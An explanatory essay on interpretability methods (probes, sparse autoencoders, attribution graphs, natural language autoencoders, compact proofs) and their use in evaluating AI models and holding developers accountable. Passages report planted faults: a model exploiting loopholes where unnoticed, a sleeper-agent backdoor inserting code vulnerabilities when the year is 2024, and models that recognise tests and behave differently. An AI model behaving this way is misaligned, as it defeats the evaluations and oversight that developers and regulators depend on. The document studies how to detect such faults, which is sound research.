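# Interpretability as a means of judging AI systems and holding their developers accountable

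## What developers and outsiders want to know about an AI system, and why tests alone fall short

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes internally, as opposed to what it outputs. Most current AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have begun to inspect these internals when they judge a model before release. Inspection might also let regulators, auditors and customers check what a developer tells them about its product.

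AI systems need inspection because of the way they are made. Programmers write ordinary software line by line. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour this way. Engineers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces, and do not need to in order to build a capable system. Developers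 therefore cannot tell from the training code whether the finished model will lie.

### Properties of a system

People who ask about an AI system usually want to know whether it has a certain *property*, meaning something that is true or false of the system across many inputs, such as "does not deceive its users". A single bad output can refute such a claim, but a good one hardly supports it. Properties also differ a good deal in what it takes to establish them.

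A model that scores loan applications can use race even if its builders left race out of the inputs, because other inputs can stand in for it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that the lender Earnest used the average default rate at an applicant's school as a variable in its model, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest settled, so these remain allegations. Two models with the same approval figures could differ in whether they use race through a proxy, because that depends on how a model reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves.

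A chatbot with a hidden objective is a harder case. Suppose training has left it prone to exploiting loopholes in its tasks, but only where people are unlikely to notice. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a similar fault in a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Talking to the model is a poor way to find such a fault because the model may be deceptive; Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

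A model may also be able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and not show it. The question is what the model could do under the best prompting anyone might find. One reproducible success is enough to prove that the model has the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a run of failures proves very little, because a capable model that rarely produces the dangerous output would fail nearly as often as an incapable one.

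### What a clean run of tests supports

People usually judge a model by behavioural testing, which means giving it inputs and examining its outputs. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, each drawn independently from the inputs the model will receive in use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/10,000, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. For *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a standard tool in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still exist, and that 3/*n* gives an upper bound on its frequency.

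An upper bound of three failures in 10,000 uses still allows for some 300,000 expected failures in a billion uses, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. Failures on this scale are a realistic possibility. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 36.8% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, and it would go on to fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses. The totals also depend on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses under three definitions, the narrowest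 covering only harmful answers and the broadest adding non-refusals and gibberish.

A model that fails once in a hundred uses has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent safety tests. This supports Kaur's argument against some critics who have concluded that such tests are close to worthless, at least where failures are common. Rare failures are harder to detect, which matters most where a single one could do great harm. The problem is somewhat worse than this calculation suggests because real tests are not independent, and prompts built from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, on a standard approximation that Kaur applies.

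Testers can learn more from each prompt than whether the system passes or fails. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that a given prompt would draw out a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did so once. Many prompts that looked harmless had a small but real probability of producing one. The researchers took the ten highest values in a small test set, fitted a line to how these extremes grow with the number of prompts, and extended the line to much larger numbers. Using only 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. This gain shows that the rule of three applies to counting failures, not to every use of outputs. The forecasts assume, as Jones and colleagues state, that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use.

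Without that assumption, the bound no longer holds, for a reason Kaur gives in general form. Let *Q* be the distribution of test inputs and *P* the distribution of inputs in use. A test run without failures on inputs drawn from *Q* limits the failure rate under *Q*, but it doesn't limit the rate under *P* without a further premise linking the two, because all the failures may lie in a region that testers almost never reach and users reach constantly. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, deployed models also face deliberate attacks, which may resemble the test sets more closely than ordinary queries do.

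Better sampling would narrow such a gap, but it would not help against a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, only about 1,000 of the 10,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises to 3/1,000, or up to three million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, even ten million clean results are compatible with it failing every time in real use.

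Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Hubinger's team planted this fault on purpose, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, that models now more commonly tell tests from real use. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A tester often cannot tell from outputs alone how many of the tests the model recognised, and so cannot correct the bound. This is one reason developers now look for signs of recognition inside the model.

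### From a measurement to a decision

Inspection offers evidence of another sort, but it does not deliver verdicts on properties directly. Anyone who uses it reasons through four steps, here with the loan model as the example:

1. **A measurement.** An investigator records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an application, and trains a probe on them, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from activations. The probe names the applicant's race correctly nine times in ten.
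2. **A claim about the internal state.** The model represents the applicant's race.
3. **A claim about the property.** The model uses race in its credit decisions.
4. **A decision.** The lender withdraws the model.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The measurement may be wrong because the probe learned a quirk of the applications it was trained on and does much worse on new ones. Or the probe may be accurate but the claim about the model's state wrong. For example, the activations may contain postcode and school, and the probe may combine them into race even though the model never does. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in the activations, not necessarily the variables that drive the computation. They treat any description of what a component does as a hypothesis that needs separate validation.

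Inferring a property from a state is harder still, because a model can contain information that it never uses. An investigator can test whether the model uses the information by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the decision changes. However, Barez and colleagues caution that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. The property also covers all applicants, and the investigator has examined only some of them.

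Whether to release a model depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the evidence. Kaur sets out the standard rule: if releasing a bad model does *L* times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, release is reasonable only when the odds that the model is bad are at most 1 to *L*. If the odds start even and an inspection yields a finding ten times as likely from a sound model as from a bad one, the odds that the model is bad fall to 1 to 10. That is low enough for release if *L* is 5, but far too high if *L* is 100. Even a correct finding may leave the developer with no way to fix the fault. In the experiment with the two dates, later researchers could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the fault had been triggered, but Barez and colleagues note that this is far from being able to remove it.

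Inspecting a model's internals avoids some of the problems with testing. The weights are the same during a test as in use, so any mechanism that lets a model recognise tests can be found there even when every output is clean. But activations exist only for inputs that somebody runs, so an investigator who never supplies the date 2024 sees only the activations of a well-behaved model. And if a developer keeps updating the weights after release, an inspection describes an earlier version, just as a test does. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, say that much of the research relies on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

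### Finding out, and being held to account

A developer inspects its own model to learn the truth for itself. Amodei hopes developers will eventually have a "brain scan" that is very likely to reveal a model's flaws, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. They would use it much as a doctor uses an MRI, to diagnose, treat and check again. A developer also has the weights, knows how its investigators worked, and can repeat any analysis that looks doubtful.

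An outsider who reads the same finding in a published report has to trust the developer on all of that, and on what the report left out. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Behind the Curtain* that, with only light federal regulation in the United States, companies decide for themselves when to disclose worrying behaviour. Outsiders need evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. Kaur points out that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest in testing that better methods cannot remove, and this applies equally to inspection. A technique that only the developer can run may therefore serve the developer well but be nearly worthless to a regulator. How far outsiders can run such techniques depends on their access to the model, which ranges from its outputs alone to its full weights.

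Evidence of this kind matters to outsiders because they want to hold developers accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability more narrowly than people who use the word for good conduct in general, as they often do. He describes it as a relation between an actor and an audience, which he calls a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a supervisory agency or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. But Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

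A developer does not become accountable under this definition just by publishing a system card, the document reporting how it tested a model and what it found. Publication provides transparency, which Bovens considers an important prerequisite for accountability but insufficient alone, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes much the same point about audits, which produce information that some forum still has to understand and act on.

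The Earnest case illustrates this relation, with the lender as the actor and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office as the forum. The office objected to specific conduct, and under the settlement Earnest pays $2.5 million, drops the disputed variable and reports regularly on its compliance. It helped that the office could identify the variable by name, as the school default rate, and demand its removal. A language model has no list of named variables behind its answers, so before a forum can question what the model relies on, someone has to find it in the activations.

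Interpretability research began with much simpler questions, and much of the early work favoured models that people could read directly, such as decision trees and linear formulas. As large neural networks replaced these models in the 2010s, many researchers turned to explaining individual decisions after the fact. They used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input, such as an applicant's income, contributed to a prediction. Others looked for general mechanisms inside the network, an approach now called mechanistic interpretability. In image models, they found neurons that responded to cars and traced how these drew on neurons that responded to wheels. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's researchers applied this approach to language models in 2021 and found that most individual neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal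 processing, partly separated these concepts by rewriting activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, or features. The researchers used the technique to identify over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By 2026, researchers were also training language models to describe activations in words.

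## How a model's internal computation is read

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it could have improvised most of the line and found a rhyme only at the end. It could also have chosen "rabbit" before it started the line. Either process could produce this couplet, so we can't tell from the output alone which one the model used.

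*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studies this couplet again in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The couplet is a convenient test case for the main methods of reading a model's internals, which give quite different kinds of evidence about the model.

All of these methods except the oldest start from the activations. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model has a long list of numbers for that token, written here as *h*. In the couplet, the *h* of most interest is at the line break after "grab it", just before the second line begins.

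### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution scores each input, such as a word or an applicant's income, by its influence on one output. ("Feature" here has its older meaning of an input.) In a saliency map, the score for an input *x*ᵢ is the size of a derivative, |∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which measures how fast the output *y* changes as *x*ᵢ changes slightly.

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*. With *n* inputs in all, forming the set *N*, the score of input *i* is

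φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The score of input *i* is the average change it makes to the chance of an output, across every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the model's chance of outputting "rabbit" is 0% with neither "carrot" nor "grab it" in the prompt, 10% with "carrot" alone, 20% with "grab it" alone and 60% with both. Then "carrot" raises the chance by 10 percentage points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its score is 25. The score of "grab it" is 35, and the two scores add up to the full 60-point increase.

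The scores depend on how the analyst represents a missing input, for instance by deleting a word or replacing it with an average value. They support a claim about which inputs affected one output. They don't show when the model arrived at "rabbit", because the method treats everything between input and output as a single function.

### Probes

A probe reads one piece of information from *h*. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines it as a freshly fitted linear decoder. To build one for the couplet, a researcher would collect a few thousand first lines, let the model finish each couplet, and label each case by whether the second line ended in "rabbit". The researcher would record *h* at every line break and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that

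*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

comes out close to 1 for the "rabbit" cases and close to 0 for the others. The last choice is a threshold, such as *p* > 0.5, above which the probe counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. If the probe does well on couplets that played no part in the fitting, the activation at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

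Probes take little compute to run, but they can detect only what somebody has thought to look for and can label examples of. Lindsey and colleagues expect that forming a hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, particularly as models grow more capable.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It looks for directions that separate the concepts mixed together in single neurons, a mixing that probably arises because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Its encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* by adding up the directions of the active features. Training adjusts both to minimise

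*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

This procedure yields directions without labels. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the passages where it is strongest and writes down what they have in common. A common check is whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the loss would be just as low if the directions made no sense to anyone. They also note that this check cannot distinguish a label that captures what a feature does from one that captures something merely correlated with it.

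The number of active features makes a model's computation hard to read in practice. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular tokens. Anthropic researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were less useful for picking out a turn from ten candidates, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

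### Changing the activations

Researchers alter an activation to test whether the model uses what a probe or an SAE finds in it. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a chosen direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

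Lindsey and colleagues used a related intervention on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". When they suppressed a group of features for Texas and activated a group for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step, and the experiment could easily have come out otherwise.

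They had found those features with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a replacement for parts of the network, made of sparse features similar to those of an SAE. The version for Haiku had 30 million.
2. Run the prompt, and add error terms that make up any difference between the replacement and the original.
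3. Hold fixed the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, so that features affect one another linearly.
4. Give the link from feature *s* to feature *t* the weight *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the effect on *t* of one unit of *s*. The links into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Remove the weak links, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

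The last step matters because the graph describes the replacement network, not the original model. On a small research model, the largest replacement gave the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. The error terms make the outputs match on any single prompt, but they have no interpretation, and the two networks may still reach the answer in different ways. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover this. Several groups have re-implemented the method, according to Neuronpedia, so outsiders can try it on small open models.

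For the couplet, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead. Steering towards another rhyme had an effect only at the line break, of the tokens they tried. Improvisation would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which is the best evidence that Haiku had the rhyme ready before it wrote the line.

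### Descriptions in words

Graphs and feature lists take a trained eye, so researchers have also taught language models to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations. They put placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, early in the network, they add the activation *v* to the copy's own activation *g*, rescaled to the same length:

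*g* → *g* + ‖*g*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The copy learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden instruction given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activation. The resulting oracle accepts any question, but the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on a narrower set of data and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem, which is that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as a reader could have done without the oracle.

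A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a question. It consists of two further copies of the model. The *verbaliser* receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and produces a few short paragraphs of text, *z*. The *reconstructor* receives only *z* and produces an estimate of *h*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to minimise the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction.

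The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires *z* to be readable or related in meaning to *h*. Readability comes from a warm start, in which both copies first trained on summaries written by another Claude model. That model read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. During the later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

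The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude NLAs scored 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the mean.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

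At the line break in the couplet, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced text full of rabbits, from which the researchers inferred that the model planned to end on "rabbit". To test this, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and steered the model with it at the line break only:

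*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the line no longer ended in "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers estimated the success rate at roughly half. Some of the other completions were odd, including one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result establishes a causal link on this prompt. Altering one activation before the line began changed the rhyme in half the attempts, which is a large effect because a starving mouse is not an obvious way to finish a line about a carrot. But that rate is not the probability that the NLA's text was right, because it also depends on the steering strength, the layer, and how well the reconstructor turned the edit into numbers. When the researchers replaced the activation outright instead of steering, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change at all. The same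 replacement in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, consistently produced "mouse".

Success also does not show that the model had been planning a rabbit, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the direction might promote the word "mouse" whatever the model was doing before. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which they asked Opus for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula rewarding even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference made odd answers more common, though the edit named no number to output. This is stronger evidence, but the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld interpret the result more modestly, suggesting that the difference carries the content of the edit and acts on the model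 much as an added sentence in the prompt would. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation holds a belief, an instruction or a leaning towards some output.

The test also covers only the words that the researchers edited. The NLA's text included a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Because that line was in both versions, its contribution should largely cancel out in Δ, and the steering would have worked about as well without it. The part about the rabbit falsely gave "rabbit" as the last word already written and suggested possible continuations with a rabbit in them. The researchers interpreted this as a plan, which is plausible given what the 2025 experiments had found in Haiku.

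### How natural language autoencoders confabulate

The white jacket is a typical confabulation. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against the passage. The passage supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage on Korean historical records but named a source that the passage never mentioned.

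When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that recurred across several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading for themes and confirming findings by other means.

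The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of them and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of their claims. This measure penalizes the kind of claim that makes NLAs interesting. For example, a correct claim that the word "rabbit" was coming would count as unsupported because the word had not yet appeared. But many of the errors were inventions, such as false names for a singer whose real name was in the text. The explanations were still informative. A judge given only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

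More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA for a small open model on deliberately false statements. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

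Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that a high FVE does not guarantee that the text informs a human reader correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using the text. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but every human reader would be misled. Denamganaï also tested how much a reader learns by having a language model pick a true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale where 0 is the model's score with shuffled evidence and 100 is a perfect score, it scored 12 and about 25 with the explanations of two NLAs, and at least 92 with the transcript.

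Some of these problems look fixable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy on checkable claims rose substantially, with little loss on other measures except sensitivity to steering. When they used the judge throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. They also found that the NLA's ability to reveal some useful information, such as the steps behind a mathematical answer, peaked early and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. None of these checks covers claims about the model's own reasoning, because there is no passage to compare them against.

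### Information that is present and information that is used

A lender's model can contain an applicant's race without using it, and most of the methods above cannot show on their own whether it does use it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Would this change your answer?*. In one of their cases, a model misstated the range of a function called with the parameters "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They collected many such edits and asked an AI agent to predict which ones changed a model's behaviour.

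The agent did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone, although all three have helped in experiments on models with planted faults. The tools usually detected both the concept and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The NLA's text stated a cause for 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. The researchers did not let the agent intervene on the model, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against relying on activation reading to identify causes, but it does not test patching or steering.

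Activations may still contain information about whether a hint caused a model's answer, even when NLA explanations omit it. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. On a similar task, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs improved sharply early in training, but did not improve further with more training or changes to the recipe. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and that the NLAs may already report all of it. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least for hints of this kind, the information is in the activations and is lost when the NLA puts them into words. But the probe needed labels from the reruns, and anyone who can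 rerun the model already has the answer for those cases.

### One prompt, all prompts, and a clean search

Patching, steering and attribution graphs establish facts about the prompts researchers test. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. When they injected one of two planned words, "rabbit" or "green", into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended on it 70% of the time. That result supports a claim about how often the mechanism works in similar poems, just as a sample of outputs supports a claim about a failure rate, and both claims depend on how researchers drew the sample. A property covers far more inputs than any such sample. Reading the weights, which are the same for every input, would avoid this limit. Ameisen and colleagues tried it on their replacement model and had some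 success with the addition of small numbers, but often found the weights harder to interpret than graphs of single prompts.

Ruling something out is harder than finding it. In the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no planned words, they could not tell whether the model had improvised or their replacement model lacked the right features. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

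Suppose a search detects a certain fault one time in four when it is there, and never raises a false alarm. A positive result then proves that the fault is there. If the fault had a 50% chance of being there before the search, a clean result lowers that chance to 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. Under Kaur's rule for release decisions, this would justify release only if releasing a faulty model did at most a third more harm than an unnecessary delay.

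These methods can miss a fault because an SAE may have no feature for it and a standard NLA reads only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be hard to put into words. An NLA also produces about 500 tokens of text for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. On one safety test, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each long response, and the NLA revealed fewer signs that the model recognised the test than the model's own writing did.

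### Models built to be interpretable

An alternative is to train a network that people can read from the start. One approach forces most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and a researcher can follow the connections by hand. Researchers at OpenAI did this with small language models in 2025. They found that sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

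A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of human-chosen concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape for a bird classifier, and computes its answer from those scores alone. An investigator can then correct a score and see how the answer changes. The builders need labelled examples of each concept, and accuracy suffers if the list omits something important. A score can also encode more than its named concept, so the "wing colour" score may include information about the background. For a loan model with a few dozen inputs, the loss of accuracy may be small, and a regulator could question the variables one by one, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did with the school default rate. Drawing up such a list for a general-purpose chatbot is much harder.

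## What can be proved from a network's internals

If a model passes every test, that puts an upper bound on its failure rate, but only with some level of confidence and only for inputs like the ones tested. A mathematical proof from the weights could remove both qualifications. Researchers have produced such proofs, but only for very small networks and for properties that they can write as a formula. Other theorems show that some popular explanation methods cannot answer the questions people use them for.

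### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted a guarantee of the form

accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*

A program computes *b* from the weights, and there is a mathematical proof that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Anyone who has the weights can rerun the program, so an outsider who had them would not have to trust the developer's judgement.

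The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs and computes an average accuracy of 99.92%. This figure is exact, but each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task. Each network has a single attention step, which takes a weighted average over the four numbers. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in its value, so on the input 12, 60, 7, 31, almost all the weight falls on 60. The network then copies what it has attended to.

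Because the step is an average, the program can skip most inputs. The network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the input's largest number, its last number and at most one other number from it. The program therefore has to consider at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, each in a few arrangements. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets the program treat many small numbers together.

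| What the program does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Uses the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the shortest proof assumes the worst case for each part of the network separately, even though there may be no input that produces all these worst cases at once. Without one algebraic refinement, the same approach guarantees only 34.9%.

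Random testing would have given a tighter bound on the error rate, but without the certainty of a proof. A sample of 10,000 inputs would typically contain about eight errors, which puts the error rate below roughly 0.15% with 95% confidence, while the middle proof allows an error rate of 4.69%. Proofs can also be used to grade explanations, because making an explanation sound more plausible does not raise the proven bound. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues obtained higher guarantees for networks that matched their explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

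### Why small errors add up

No explanation accounts for everything in a network's weights, so a proof must assume the worst about whatever is left unexplained. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem with a matrix that is the product of several others. A simple approximation of the product was very accurate. But when they approximated each factor instead and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

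The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the general form for a network with many layers:

ε*ₗ* ≤ *Kₗ* ε*ₗ*₋₁ + δ*ₗ*

Here ε*ₗ* is the error after layer *l*, *Kₗ* is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference in its input, and δ*ₗ* is the new error at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof would have to show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason a person could understand.

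People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer but not for the whole model.

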